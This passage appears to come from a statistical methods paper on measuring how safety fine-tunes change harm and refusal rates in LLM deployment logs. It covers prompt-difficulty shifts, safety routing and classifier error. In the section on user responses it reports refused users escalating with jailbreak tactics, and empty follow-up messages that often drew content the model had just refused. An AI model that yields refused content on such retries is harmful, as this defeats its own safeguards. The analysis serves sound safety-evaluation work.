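Changes in the prompts may not explain all of the variation within releases. Williams and colleagues warn that OpenAI also updated the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before the user's first message, and made other adjustments while a release was in service. Chance probably contributed too. The GPT-5 sample held about 200,000 conversations over nearly 14 weeks, or fewer than 15,000 a week. At the self-harm rate the researchers measured, 5.6 per 100,000, an average week would contain less than one case. For a typical category, then, a moderate change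 after a release gives an analyst little reason to assume that the new model caused it.

Prompts can differ more between groups of users than they do over time. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, compared sets of WildChat prompts using a similarity score that approaches 0 as two sets become less alike. The score averaged 0.54 between prompts from different periods and 0.05 between prompts from different places, such as California and Tokyo. Opening a service in a new country might therefore change its traffic more than several months of ordinary drift. An analyst can't infer the direction of the bias from this score, though, because unfamiliar prompts may be harder or easier.

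### What moves difficulty around an update

The direction of the bias depends on why prompt difficulty shifted. The table shows the usual sign of the bias for each cause when estimating the fixed-prompt effect on harm. The last column marks the shifts that count toward the total deployment effect.

| Cause | Later prompts | Bias in the fixed-prompt effect | Part of the total deployment effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
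| Developer ships a fix after a temporary burst of hard prompts | Easier | Downward | No |
| A jailbreak is still spreading at the release | Harder | Upward | No |
| A router sends sensitive chats away from the logged model | Easier | Downward | No |
| A router sends sensitive chats to the logged model | Harder | Upward | No |
| Season or news | Either | Either | No |
| New users arrive | Either | Either | Only those the fine-tune attracts |
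| Refused users retry or escalate | Harder | Upward | Yes |
| Refused users leave | Easier | Downward | Yes |

Developers often release a safety update because harm has just risen. If a temporary burst of hard prompts caused the rise, harm would have fallen again anyway, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Suppose hard prompts in the running example normally make up 4% of traffic but reach 6% in the month before the fix. The old model's harm rate that month is 0.788%. After the release, the hard share returns to 4% and the new model's harm rate is 0.296%, so the measured change is −0.492 percentage points. The true effect on the earlier traffic is −0.394 points, so the bias is −0.098 points and makes the fine-tune look more effective than it is. Even if the fine-tune had done nothing, the drop in hard prompts would have cut the measured harm rate by a quarter.

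A longer baseline reduces this bias, because the burst then makes up less of the earlier period. The bias reverses if a developer ships a fix while a new jailbreak is still spreading, because later traffic is then harder and the comparison understates the improvement.

**Routing.** In September 2025, Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, announced a test of a safety router (statement reposted by Willison, 2025). When a conversation touches on sensitive or emotional topics, ChatGPT may switch temporarily to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations. It switches message by message.

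Suppose that a router removes three of every four hard prompts from the default model's traffic in the running example. Out of every 100 prompts, 96 easy ones and one hard one remain. The default model's harm rate falls from 0.592% to 0.301% without any retraining, almost the same fall that the fine-tune would produce by halving harm on every prompt. The logs of the model that receives the removed prompts have the opposite problem, because its traffic suddenly becomes harder.

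Combining the logs of all the models avoids both shifts, but the comparison then measures the router and the fine-tune together. Because messages are routed individually, one conversation can also contain answers from two models. An analyst who assigns each conversation to a single model will credit some of the safer model's answers to the other one.

Prompt difficulty can shift with the academic calendar and the news. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) describes a university tool whose use rose before midterm and final exams and fell during the autumn break. A general chat service probably sees a weaker version of this cycle. If students mostly send routine coursework, their departure raises the share of hard prompts and biases the comparison upward, but if they also send most of the jailbreak attempts, their departure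 biases it downward. A widely reported suicide could also raise the number of difficult conversations for a few weeks, and the direction of the bias depends on whether those weeks fall before or after the release.

**New users.** *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) examines the use of Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. Simple factual queries fell from 62.4% of conversations to 49.2%, while requests to generate text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. The study also followed about 12,000 individual users, whose habits barely changed. Changes across the whole population were about three times as large, because newcomers behaved differently from earlier adopters.

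A simple precaution is to compare only people who used the service both before and after the release. This would remove the effect of new users, but not of changes in what existing users ask. For example, *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that its participants came to use ChatGPT for more sensitive topics over time, including mental health. If such topics draw more harmful responses, that trend biases the estimated change in harmful responses upward.

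New users could make prompts easier or harder on average. People attracted by publicity may ask simple questions, lowering the share of hard prompts, while others may come to test the new model's limits. Williams and colleagues began measuring GPT-5.4 a week after its release, which would leave out the earliest testers.

The mix of conversations in the logs can also change when the users stay the same. Williams and colleagues list privacy updates as one cause, because these change which conversations the developer may analyse. If people with sensitive conversations are the most likely to opt out, the remaining logs look easier and the bias is downward.

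Findings from WildChat need particular care. Hicke and Tomlinson found that it over-represents heavy users and that its later months contain many automated prompts built from templates, so they mainly used data from before September 2024. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports that one topic grew from 34% of conversations in January 2025 to 60% in June. Templated prompts could account for some of that growth.

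### How users respond to a refusal

A fine-tune that makes a model refuse more often also changes what users send next. Kireyev's method for studying this relies on the randomness in language models' output, which means the same prompt can be refused in one conversation and answered in another. One request, for a synopsis of a cartoon episode in which a character hypnotises her cousin, appeared word for word in ten conversations with GPT-4-Turbo, which refused nine times and complied once. Which users got a refusal was therefore largely random, much as in a randomised trial.

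Few prompts recur exactly, so Kireyev combined such cases with a statistical adjustment. The outcome is whether the user sends another message after the model's first response. For each conversation, the method uses the opening prompt's moderation score and embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the prompt's content, to predict the probability of a refusal and the probability that the user continues. It then uses both predictions to compare refused conversations with similar answered ones.

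Thirteen combinations of model and dataset had enough data for a precise estimate. A refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points in seven of them and had no clear effect in the other six. The method assumes that no unrecorded property of a prompt affects both the chance of refusal and the chance of another message. In six of the 13 combinations, such a property would have to triple the odds of refusal between matched prompts before the effect lost statistical significance.

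Kireyev also had a language model classify 3,046 messages that users sent after a refusal. Of those that were not empty, 58% retried or rephrased the request, 20% escalated with jailbreak tactics, 10% moved to a new topic and 8% complained. After an answered prompt, 6.5% of messages used jailbreak tactics. In the GPT-3.5-turbo data, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. An empty message prompts the model to respond again, and in a spot check, the new response often contained what the model had just refused to provide.

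More refusals can therefore raise or lower prompt difficulty. The study can't show whether giving up or trying again has a larger effect across a whole service, because it records only the next message in the same conversation, not whether a refused user comes back the following week.

Simple retries may have only a small effect. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the old model refuses 50% of hard prompts and the new one 70%, and that 40% of refused users try once more. If 4 in every 100 prompts are hard before retries, and we ignore retries of easy prompts, hard prompts make up 4.8% of the total under the old model and 5.1% under the new. This difference adds about 0.015 points of upward bias to the estimate, when the true effect is −0.33. The bias would be larger if users retried repeatedly or switched to jailbreaks.

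An analyst who wants the fixed-prompt effect can reduce this bias by counting only the response to the first message of each conversation. Some bias remains because some users who are refused paste the same prompt into a new conversation. An estimate of the total deployment effect needs to include the later messages, because the release failed to prevent any harm that follows a successful retry.

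### Adjusting for a noisy measure of difficulty

Logs don't record difficulty, but an analyst can compute a proxy, such as a moderation score, and include it in the regression. We can work out how much this helps using the earlier linear model without the other recorded variables, where the unadjusted bias is γδ and v is the variation in difficulty within each period.

Let the proxy be C = U + w, where w is random error unrelated to the difficulty of the prompt, the period or the harm. Within either period, some of the variation in C reflects real differences in difficulty and the rest is error. The proxy's reliability is the share that is real:

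λ = var(v) / [var(v) + var(w)]

(Until now λ has stood for the coefficient on X.) When C rises by one unit within a period, the best linear prediction of U rises by only λ. The prediction of U from both A and C therefore has the form

U = constant + π·A + λ·C + remainder

From before the release to after it, the averages of U and C both rise by δ. Taking the difference between the two periods on each side gives δ = π + λδ, so π = δ(1 − λ). Substituting this prediction for U in the linear model of H shows what a regression of H on A and C estimates:

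adjusted estimate = τ + γδ(1 − λ)

A perfect proxy removes all of the bias, a useless one removes none, and anything in between shrinks the bias without changing its sign. The proxy's scale doesn't matter, because λ is also the square of the correlation between C and U within a period. A score that has a correlation of 0.7 with U removes about half of the bias, and one with a correlation of 0.5 removes a quarter.

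Adding the difficulty proxy lowers the estimate by γδλ, which has the same sign as the remaining bias. Under these assumptions, the true effect lies further in the direction the estimate moved. For example, if the estimate falls when the analyst adjusts for difficulty, the true effect is lower still. The analyst can therefore learn the sign of the bias from the logs without knowing in advance whether traffic became harder.

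Many proxies only flag a prompt as hard or not. Epidemiologists had long assumed that adjusting for an imperfect flag gives a result between the unadjusted estimate and the truth. Ogburn and VanderWeele (2011) proved this for a confounder with two levels in *On the Nondifferential Misclassification of a Binary Confounder*. The proof requires that the flag's error rates be the same in both groups and not depend on the outcome.

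The next table applies such a flag to the running example when the share of hard prompts rises from 4% to 10%. The adjustment calculates the new model's harm rate separately for flagged and unflagged prompts, then weights the two rates by each group's share of prompts before the release. The true effect on the old traffic is −0.296 points.

| Hard prompts flagged | Easy prompts flagged | Adjusted estimate (points) | Share of bias removed |
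|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −0.296 | 100% |
| 80% | 2% | −0.184 | 62% |
| 80% | 10% | −0.094 | 31% |
| 50% | 10% | −0.037 | 12% |
| No adjustment | No adjustment | −0.002 | 0% |

Adjusting for a flag that catches 80% of hard prompts and wrongly marks 10% of easy ones leaves more than two thirds of the bias. Hard prompts are so rare that most flagged prompts are easy. The hard share of flagged prompts rises from 25% before the release to 47% after it, so the flagged prompts are still harder on average after the release than before.

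For an effect averaged over everyone, Ogburn and VanderWeele also require the confounder to move the outcome in the same direction in the treated and untreated groups. In their counterexample, it raises the risk in one group and lowers it in the other, and adjusting for an imperfect flag moves the estimated risk ratio from 1.244 to 1.203, further from the true 1.246. They show that the condition is unnecessary for the effect on either group alone. In deployment logs, the effects on the treated and untreated groups are the effects on the new and old traffic. The result therefore still holds when a fine-tune makes a particular jailbreak less harmful than an ordinary prompt, as long as the analyst weights by one period's traffic instead of averaging over both.

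Where the condition does matter, the analyst can test it using the flag. Peña (2020), in *On the Monotonicity of a Nondifferentially Mismeasured Binary Confounder*, proved that if the condition holds for the flag, it also holds for the true confounder. So if flagged prompts produce more harm than unflagged ones both before and after the release, the adjusted estimate lies between the unadjusted estimate and the truth. Peña also simulated 10,000 randomly chosen sets of probabilities. The adjusted estimate lay between the two in 94% of them, including most of those that violated the condition, but it was typically closer to the unadjusted estimate than to the truth. *On the Non-Monotonicity of a Non-Differentially Mismeasured Binary Confounder* (2021) identifies some violations under which the adjusted estimate still lies between the two. Its examples assume a confounder present in exactly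 half the population, which doesn't describe hard prompts.

*A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder* (Zhang and Lee, 2024) gives conditions under which the same result holds for differences, ratios and odds ratios when difficulty has many ordered levels. As with causal graphs, harm must never fall as difficulty rises, and the proportion of prompts from after the release must never fall either (or never rise, if traffic became easier). Prompts with higher proxy scores must also have a higher distribution of true difficulty. Many kinds of random error meet this last condition, including normally distributed noise, and so does sorting an exact score into bands.

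### When adjusting makes the bias worse

Ogburn and VanderWeele recount an earlier correction by Brenner, who showed that adjusting for a misclassified confounder with more than two levels can increase the bias or reverse it. In the three-level example from the discussion of average difficulty, medium prompts rose from 6% of traffic to 18%, while hard ones fell from 4% to 2%. The true effect on the old traffic was −0.302 points, and the unadjusted estimate was −0.388. If a flag perfectly separates easy prompts from all others but can't distinguish medium from hard, adjusting for it gives −0.446, which raises the size of the bias from 0.086 points to 0.144.

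The flagged group doubled in size after the release, which made the later traffic look worse, but it also became milder, with hard prompts falling from 40% of the group to 10%. These two changes partly cancelled in the unadjusted comparison. Adjusting for the flag corrects for the group's growth but not for its milder mix of prompts. Zhang and Lee's conditions exclude this case because medium prompts became more common after the release while hard ones became rarer.

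A proxy whose errors change over time causes a different problem. Suppose that after the release, prompts of the same difficulty score d higher than before. The average of C then rises by δ + d, and the same derivation gives a remaining bias of

γδ(1 − λ) − γλd

Even if traffic did not change, adjusting for the score would create a bias of −γλd. A more reliable score makes this worse, because the regression gives it more weight. If a developer makes its moderation tool stricter around the time of the release, d is positive, later prompts look harder than they are, and the adjusted estimate makes the fine-tune look better than it is. Adding the score lowers the estimate, which an analyst would normally take as a sign that the true value is lower still, but here the true value is higher.

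*Differential misclassification of confounders in comparative evaluation of hospital care quality*, a study of caesarean sections in Italy, warns that when errors in a confounder differ between groups, the size and direction of the bias become unpredictable. In deployment logs, an analyst may at least know the sign of d. Rescoring all the prompts with one version of the moderation tool removes any drift caused by the tool itself, but not drift caused by users learning to disguise their requests. When users do this, equally difficult prompts receive lower scores, so d is negative and the adjusted estimate makes the fine-tune look worse than it is.

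Scores computed from the model's response fail for a related reason. If the moderation tool scores the whole exchange, a safer answer lowers the score, so the fine-tune itself makes d negative. The adjustment then counts some of the improvement as a fall in difficulty and understates the fine-tune's effect. Later user messages have the same problem as conversation length, because they depend on the model's earlier replies. Kireyev avoided the problem by scoring only the opening message.

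### What adjustment did in real logs

Kireyev reports that refusals by Koala-13b, an early open chat model, appeared to lower the chance of another message by 21 points before adjusting for the prompt and by 3 points after. Most of the apparent effect came from the prompts, because refusals were concentrated among risky ones, and users who wrote those prompts tended to stop early whatever the response. These figures show how far a comparison can move once an analyst accounts for the content of prompts, though they are not estimates of a fine-tune's effect.

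In the risky WildChat sample for GPT-4o-mini, the raw estimate was +2 points, and the adjusted estimate was −4.8 after leaving out prompts with very high or very low predicted chances of refusal. This reversal is weak evidence about the model, because the interval around the main adjusted estimate, −11.5 to +1.8, includes zero. But it shows that a raw comparison may have the wrong sign.

Matching refused and answered prompts on a moderation score alone did much less. For Koala-13b, it gave −16 points, removing about 5 of the 18 points that the full adjustment removed. In one example from Kireyev, a request for computer code to destroy the world was matched with a medical exam question about the facial nerve, because both had scores of about 0.012. A score that is nearly the same for two such different prompts is a poor proxy for difficulty.

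Score matching also didn't always produce a result between the raw gap and the full adjustment. In the risky sample for GPT-4o-mini, it gave −14.1 points, well beyond the main adjusted estimate of −4.9. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because the full adjustment may be incomplete and the methods don't compare exactly the same conversations. But an analyst with only a moderation score should not assume that the true effect lies further in the direction that matching moved the estimate.

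Adjustment also depends on overlap: each kind of prompt must occur in both groups being compared. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky prompts, leaving few answered ones for comparison. Its raw gap was −16 points and the full adjustment gave −24.5, but using only prompts with a predicted chance of refusal between 10% and 90% gave −18. For Claude-1, the three figures were −11, −25 and −13. Kireyev concludes that the full adjustment over-corrected by extrapolating to prompts with no close counterparts. The restricted estimates are more trustworthy, but they apply only to the prompts that remain.

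A before-and-after comparison has poor overlap whenever a new kind of prompt appears. If a jailbreak first circulates after the release, the earlier logs contain no responses to it from the old model, so a regression can only extrapolate from similar prompts. Excluding the new prompts gives a more reliable estimate for the rest of the traffic, but omits what may be the most harmful part.

The most direct remedy would be to match nearly identical prompts from before and after the release, since their difficulty is nearly the same. Kireyev's data suggest that such pairs are scarce. In the three largest WildChat samples, 85% to 96% of the matched pairs came from the same calendar month, and 77% to 84% from the same IP address. Most close matches were one person resubmitting a prompt within weeks, so few would fall on opposite sides of an update.

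## How classifier mistakes bias the comparison

The classifier mislabels some responses, so the comparison could be wrong even if exactly the same prompts arrived before and after a release. Randomly assigning users to the old or the new model would not solve this. *Sensitivity Analysis for Binary Outcome Misclassification in Randomization Tests via Integer Programming* (2022) explains that randomisation protects a trial from confounding but not from mistakes in recording the outcome. The problem can remain even if the person recording the outcome doesn't know who received which treatment. Similarly, a developer can run the classifier without telling it which model wrote each response, but the two models write differently, and the classifier may mislabel one style more often.

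### From the true harm rate to the measured one

A classifier's sensitivity (se) is the share of truly harmful responses that it flags. Its false-positive rate (fp) is the share of harmless responses that it flags. If p is the true harm rate, then

measured rate = se·p + fp·(1 − p) = fp + J·p

where J = se − fp. J is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless responses equally often. From here on, p₀ and p₁ with no u after them are the true harm rates before and after the release, not mixes of prompts.

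Suppose the classifier in the running example has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 responses before the release, 592 are harmful, and the classifier flags 474 of them. It also flags 994 of the 99,408 harmless ones, so the measured harm rate is 1.468%, about two and a half times the true rate of 0.592%. After the release, it flags 237 harmful and 997 harmless responses, so the measured rate is 1.234%, more than four times the true rate of 0.296%.

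Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that a classifier's measured rate is too high when the true rate is below fp/(fp + 1 − se), because false alarms then outnumber missed harms, and too low when the true rate is above it. For this classifier the threshold is 4.8%.

The same formula applies when a developer has set a limit on harm. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit on the true failure rate into the equivalent limit on the measured rate. For this classifier, a limit of 0.5% on true harm becomes a limit of 1.395% on measured harm. The new model's measured rate of 1.234% meets that limit, but a developer who compared it directly with 0.5% would conclude that the model had failed.

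### Splitting the measured change

Let se₀ and fp₀ be the classifier's error rates before the release and se₁ and fp₁ those after it. To see where a measured change comes from, imagine that the harm rate changes first and the classifier's error rates change afterwards. With the old error rates, the measured rate moves from fp₀ + J₀·p₀ to fp₀ + J₀·p₁, a change of J₀·(p₁ − p₀). The new error rates then apply to a harm rate of p₁. Harmful responses are a share p₁ of the total, so the change in sensitivity adds (se₁ − se₀)·p₁, and the change in the false-positive rate acts on the remaining 1 − p₁. Altogether,

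measured difference = J₀·(p₁ − p₀) + (se₁ − se₀)·p₁ + (fp₁ − fp₀)·(1 − p₁)

This identity is exact for expected rates. We could equally let the error rates change first, which replaces J₀ with J₁ and the weights p₁ and 1 − p₁ with p₀ and 1 − p₀ but leaves the total the same.

The difference p₁ − p₀ is the change in true harm in the logs, so it includes any bias from a shift in traffic. Everything else in the identity comes from the classifier. The terms for sensitivity and false positives together make up E, the changing classifier error.

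### Constant error shrinks the difference

If the classifier's error rates are the same in both periods, E is zero and the measured difference is J times the true one. In the running example, the measured difference is 0.79 × −0.296, or −0.234 percentage points. False positives add the same base amount to the measured rates before and after the update, so that amount cancels in the subtraction.

Dunn and Beltran (2026), in *Beyond survivorship bias*, derive the same shrinkage for AI systems that design drugs. These systems may propose kinds of compounds that chemists used to exclude as unsafe, and an imperfect classifier decides which compounds are of those kinds. The measured change in their share is the true change multiplied by (se + specificity − 1), which equals J because specificity is one minus the false-positive rate.

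The difference keeps its sign as long as J is positive, which requires only that the classifier flag a larger share of harmful responses than of harmless ones. Most classifiers probably meet this condition, but a crude keyword filter might not, because it could flag refusals that repeat the user's dangerous words and miss harmful answers written in bland language.

This bias is toward zero, so whether it is upward or downward depends on the sign of the true change. An analyst who has enough data and is certain that the error is constant can infer that sign from the measured change and treat the size of the measured change as a lower limit on the size of the change in true harm.

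Bias toward zero is unsafe when the purpose is to rule out harm, as Dunn and Beltran point out for their own setting, though people often regard it as safe because it makes claims of success more modest. Suppose a developer will accept an update as long as it raises the harm rate by less than 0.1 points. With this classifier, a true rise of 0.12 points appears as 0.095, so the update passes.

### Ratios suffer more when harm is rare

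Developers often report relative changes, such as a 65% fall, but false positives do not cancel when one rate is divided by another. In the running example, the measured rate fell from 1.468% to 1.234%, a drop of 16%, while the true rate of harm fell by half. The measured difference in percentage points was 79% of the true difference, but the measured relative fall was only 32% of the true relative fall.

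With constant error,

measured relative fall = true relative fall × J·p₀ / (fp + J·p₀)

The multiplier is the share of the earlier measured rate that depends on harm. It approaches zero as harm becomes rare, because false positives then make up nearly all flagged responses. Throughout the table, the classifier is the same and the fine-tune halves true harm.

| True harm rate before | Measured before | Measured after | Measured relative fall |
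|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.900% | 4.950% | 44% |
| 0.592% | 1.468% | 1.234% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 1.079% | 1.040% | 3.7% |
| 0.01% | 1.008% | 1.004% | 0.4% |

In every row, the measured difference in points is still 79% of the true difference.

*Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias* (Ii, Hiro and Nakazuru, 2022) gives an equivalent formula for medical database studies. The formula describes the classifier by a single number, sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, which is 80 here. At a baseline harm rate of 0.592%, that number would have to be about 1,500 for the measured relative fall to be nine tenths of the true one. A classifier with 80% sensitivity could then flag only about one harmless response in 1,900.

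Classifier mistakes can shrink the risk ratio considerably even when the outcome is fairly common. *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies* considers an event that happens to 10% of people exposed to a risk factor and 5% of others. With 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate, the measured risk ratio is 1.46 instead of the true 2. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* reports two case studies in which treatment effects were underestimated, whether expressed as differences, ratios or odds ratios.

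The measured ratio is correct, however, if the classifier never flags a harmless response, because the measured rates are then se·p₀ and se·p₁ and the sensitivity cancels. *Identification of vaccine effects when exposure status is unknown* (2021) describes this as a well-known result in epidemiology. The difference still shrinks. If the running example's classifier had no false positives, it would measure 0.474% before the update and 0.237% after, a correct 50% fall but a difference of only −0.237 points.

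A developer could approximate this case by having people check every flagged response and discard the false alarms. The same paper mentions a similar proposal for disease studies, in which a screening programme removes the false positives. Reviewers wouldn't see the harms the classifier missed, but this wouldn't affect the ratio as long as the classifier missed the same share in both periods.

### When the error rates change

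If the classifier's error rates differ between the two periods, the change adds a spurious difference to the estimate, and this difference does not shrink as the true effect does. A rise in sensitivity or the false-positive rate pushes the estimate up, and a fall in either pushes it down, whether the fine-tune reduced harm, increased it or did nothing.

If the classifier becomes stricter, its sensitivity and false-positive rate both rise, so E is positive and the fine-tune looks worse. If it becomes more lenient, the opposite happens. If it becomes more accurate, sensitivity rises while the false-positive rate falls, and the sign of E depends on which change affects E more.

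When harm is rare, changes in the false-positive rate nearly always affect the comparison more than changes in sensitivity. In the running example, the change in sensitivity applies to the 0.296% of later responses that are harmful, while the change in the false-positive rate applies to the other 99.704%. A one-point change in the false-positive rate therefore shifts E 337 times as much as a one-point change in sensitivity. A classifier upgrade that raises sensitivity by 10 points and lowers the false-positive rate by 0.1 points gives an E of −0.070 points, which makes the fine-tune look more effective than it is.

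Throughout the next table, the classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1.0% before the release, and it measures a rate of 1.468% in that period. Only its error rates after the release vary. The true change is −0.296 percentage points, a relative decrease of 50%.

| Sensitivity after | False-positive rate after | Measured rate after | Difference (points) | Relative change |
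|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.0% | 1.234% | −0.234 | −16% |
| 80% | 1.3% | 1.533% | +0.065 | +4% |
| 80% | 0.5% | 0.735% | −0.732 | −50% |
| 100% | 1.0% | 1.293% | −0.175 | −12% |
| 60% | 1.0% | 1.175% | −0.293 | −20% |

If the classifier's false-positive rate rises from 1.0% to 1.3%, a fine-tune that halved harm appears to have increased it. A much larger change in the classifier, an improvement in sensitivity from 80% to 100%, can't make the halved harm appear to have increased.

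If the false-positive rate falls to 0.5%, the measured improvement in percentage points is about 2.5 times the true one. The measured relative fall happens to be correct, because the drop in false positives offsets the dilution that a constant error rate would have caused. An analyst who checked only the relative fall would therefore miss the error.

The reverse can happen when there are no false positives in either period. If sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%, the measured rate drops from 0.474% to 0.178%, and a true 50% cut looks like a 62.5% cut. The difference in percentage points happens to be correct here, at −0.296, because the fall in sensitivity adds −0.059 points, which offsets the shrinkage. The direction of a classifier's bias can therefore depend on whether the developer reports the change in percentage points or in percent.

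Real harm rates can be much lower than the example's, which makes the comparison sensitive to even smaller changes in the false-positive rate. When J is positive, the measured rate can't be lower than the false-positive rate. Williams and colleagues found 5.6 self-harm flags per 100,000 responses for GPT-5, so the false-positive rate was at most 0.0056%, apart from chance error. That is far below 1%, but some or all of those flags could still be false alarms. An increase of about 0.02 percentage points in the false-positive rate would be enough to produce the whole rise in flagged hate content between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

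A classifier can be equally accurate in both periods and still have different error rates in each. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe two systems that each respond harmfully to half of a set of attacks. An automated judge is right 80% of the time about both, but its labels give an attack success rate of 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. These figures imply a sensitivity of 76% and a false-positive rate of 16% on the first system's responses, against 90% and 30% on the second's. The judge is more likely to flag the second system's responses, whether or not they are harmful. So reporting a classifier's overall accuracy for each model isn't enough to show that the comparison is fair.

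### How much change it takes

Even a small change in the error rates can bias the estimate away from zero. *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be* gives examples in which errors that are only approximately constant do this to an association. In the running example, constant error rates make the improvement look 0.062 points smaller than it is. A fall in the false-positive rate from 1.00% to 0.94% cancels this bias, and any larger fall exaggerates the improvement. A rise to about 1.23% hides the improvement completely.

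Meyer and Mittag (2017), in *Misclassification in binary choice models*, derived formulas for the bias when errors in a yes-or-no outcome are related to the other variables, and found that estimates still shrink toward zero in most situations. They also found that wrongly restricting how the errors relate to those variables made the bias worse for every estimator they examined. The first finding is little help for rare harms, where a change of a few hundredths of a percentage point in the false-positive rate can determine the direction of the bias.

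An analyst who doesn't know the classifier's error rates can still calculate how much they would have to change to explain a result. VanderWeele and Li (2018) prove in *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* that when the measured ratio of later to earlier harm is below 1, changes in classifier error can account for the whole apparent drop only if se₁/se₀ or fp₁/fp₀ is no higher than that ratio. The running example's measured ratio is 0.84, so if the fine-tune had no effect, either sensitivity or the false-positive rate must have fallen by at least 16%.

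Meeting that condition may not be enough. To explain the result alone, the false-positive rate would have to fall by 24%, from 1.0% to 0.76%, or sensitivity would have to fall by about half, from 80% to 40.5%. The drop in sensitivity is much easier to dismiss as an explanation.

VanderWeele and Li's theorem also bounds the true effect. If the analyst is confident that neither error rate fell by more than 10%, the true ratio is at most 0.84/0.90, or 0.93, so harm fell by at least 7%. This bound greatly understates the effect of a fine-tune that halved harm, but it shows that harm fell. It also requires much less information than a full set of error rates, which analysts can seldom obtain without a validation study.

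### Errors that depend on the prompt

A classifier's overall error rates can change even if its error rates on each kind of prompt stay the same. Its overall false-positive rate is an average across kinds of prompts, weighted by how many harmless responses each kind produces. If the classifier makes more mistakes on hard prompts, the average changes when the share of hard prompts does.

Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 0.6% of harmless responses to easy prompts and 12% of harmless responses to hard prompts, which often discuss dangerous subjects. Its sensitivity is 80% on both kinds of prompt. If hard prompts make up 4% of traffic before the release and 10% under the new model, the overall false-positive rate rises from 1.01% to 1.69%. The measured harm rate then rises by 0.67 points, from 1.480% to 2.151%, although true harm is almost the same in the two periods (0.592% and 0.590%).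 The unchanged classifier therefore produces a false increase more than twice the size of the fine-tune's real effect.

A successful fine-tune can slightly raise the classifier's overall false-positive rate, the share of harmless responses it flags, even when the share of hard prompts stays at 4%. Here the rate rises from 1.01% to 1.03%, because the new model gives safe answers to some hard prompts that used to draw harmful ones, and the classifier is more likely to flag a safe answer when the prompt is hard.

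Statisticians call this covariate-related misclassification. *Statistical inference for association studies in the presence of binary outcome misclassification* (2023) notes that its effects are well known but work on recovering unbiased estimates is limited. If the logs recorded difficulty, an analyst could apply the identity separately to easy and hard prompts, and the error would be constant within each group. Logs usually don't record difficulty, and its absence also weakens statistical corrections. In simulations, *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) found that a correction that otherwise worked failed to remove the bias when an omitted variable affected both the outcome and the classifier's mistakes.

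A similar problem arises if the classifier runs on only part of the traffic. To save money, a developer might run a cheap filter first and send only the responses it flags to the classifier. Let v be the share of responses sent to the classifier, and suppose that every harmful response is sent. The measured rate across all traffic is then J·p + fp·v, so a change in v adds fp·(v₁ − v₀) to the difference. Dunn and Beltran derive the same extra term for compounds that reach a decision point, and warn that shrinkage toward zero is no longer guaranteed. With a 1% false-positive rate, an increase in v from 20% to 30% adds 0.1 percentage points. In the running example, this would cancel over 40% of the fall that the classifier would otherwise measure.

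### A tendency across samples

Jurek, Greenland and colleagues (2005) argue in *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects* that bias concerns the average estimate, so it doesn't determine what happens in any one study. They are objecting to the way many analysts remember the results above, as a rule that random error always biases an estimate toward zero. With a constant error rate, every harmless response has the same chance of a false flag before and after the release, but the classifier may still, by luck, wrongly flag 1.1% of them in one period's sample and 0.9% in the other's.

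Whitcomb and Naimi (2020), in *Things Don't Always Go as Expected*, simulated how often such luck matters. They created 500 data sets of 5,000 people each, in which an exposure doubled the risk of an outcome, and then misclassified some people's exposure at random. When the measurement caught 95% of exposed people and made no false positives, the average estimate was slightly too low, but the misclassified exposure gave a higher estimate than the correctly measured one in 46% of the data sets. That share was still 40% when the measurement caught only 40% of exposed people. It fell to 4% or less whenever the measurement also wrongly marked at least 5% of unexposed people as exposed. Logs normally record which model served a prompt, so their mistakes are in the outcome instead of the exposure, but the same distinction between an average and a single sample applies.

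In a small sample, the estimate can overstate the improvement even though it understates it on average. If the running example's classifier labels 10,000 responses in each period, the measured difference has a mean of −0.234 points and a standard error of 0.163. About 35% of such samples would show a fall larger than the true 0.296 points, and about 8% would show a rise. With a million responses per period, the mean is still −0.234 points, but the standard error is 0.016 and fewer than one sample in 10,000 would overstate the improvement.

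Van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020) warn in *Reflection on modern methods* that selecting results by statistical significance can also lead to overestimates. With 10,000 responses per period, a measured fall must exceed about 0.32 points to be significant at the usual 5% level, which is more than the true effect. A developer who announced only significant improvements would therefore overstate this one whenever they announced it, even though the classifier's errors bias the estimate toward zero.

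### Refusal labels

The same identity applies to refusals, with p as the true refusal rate, sensitivity as the share of refusals that the classifier recognises, and the false-positive rate as the share of answered prompts that it counts as refused. In the earlier example, the fine-tune raised the refusal rate from 2.96% to 4.72%, a true increase of 1.76 points. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and a 2% false-positive rate measures 4.60% and 6.15%, an increase of 1.55 points.

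The bias is again toward zero, which here means downward because refusals rose. Constant error therefore makes both the fall in harm and the rise in refusals look smaller than they were, understating both the benefit and the downside of safety training. Harder traffic, by contrast, usually hides the fall in harm but exaggerates the rise in refusals.

Sensitivity affects measured refusal rates more than measured harm rates because refusals are more common. For refusals, a one-point change in the false-positive rate shifts the measured rate about 20 times as much as a one-point change in sensitivity. For harm, it shifts the rate 337 times as much. A large drop in sensitivity can therefore make a rise in refusals look like a fall. Suppose the classifier looks for stock apologies, and the new model declines by changing the subject or offering safer information. If this lowers sensitivity from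 90% to 50%, the measured refusal rate drops from 4.60% to 4.27%, even though the true rate rises by more than half.

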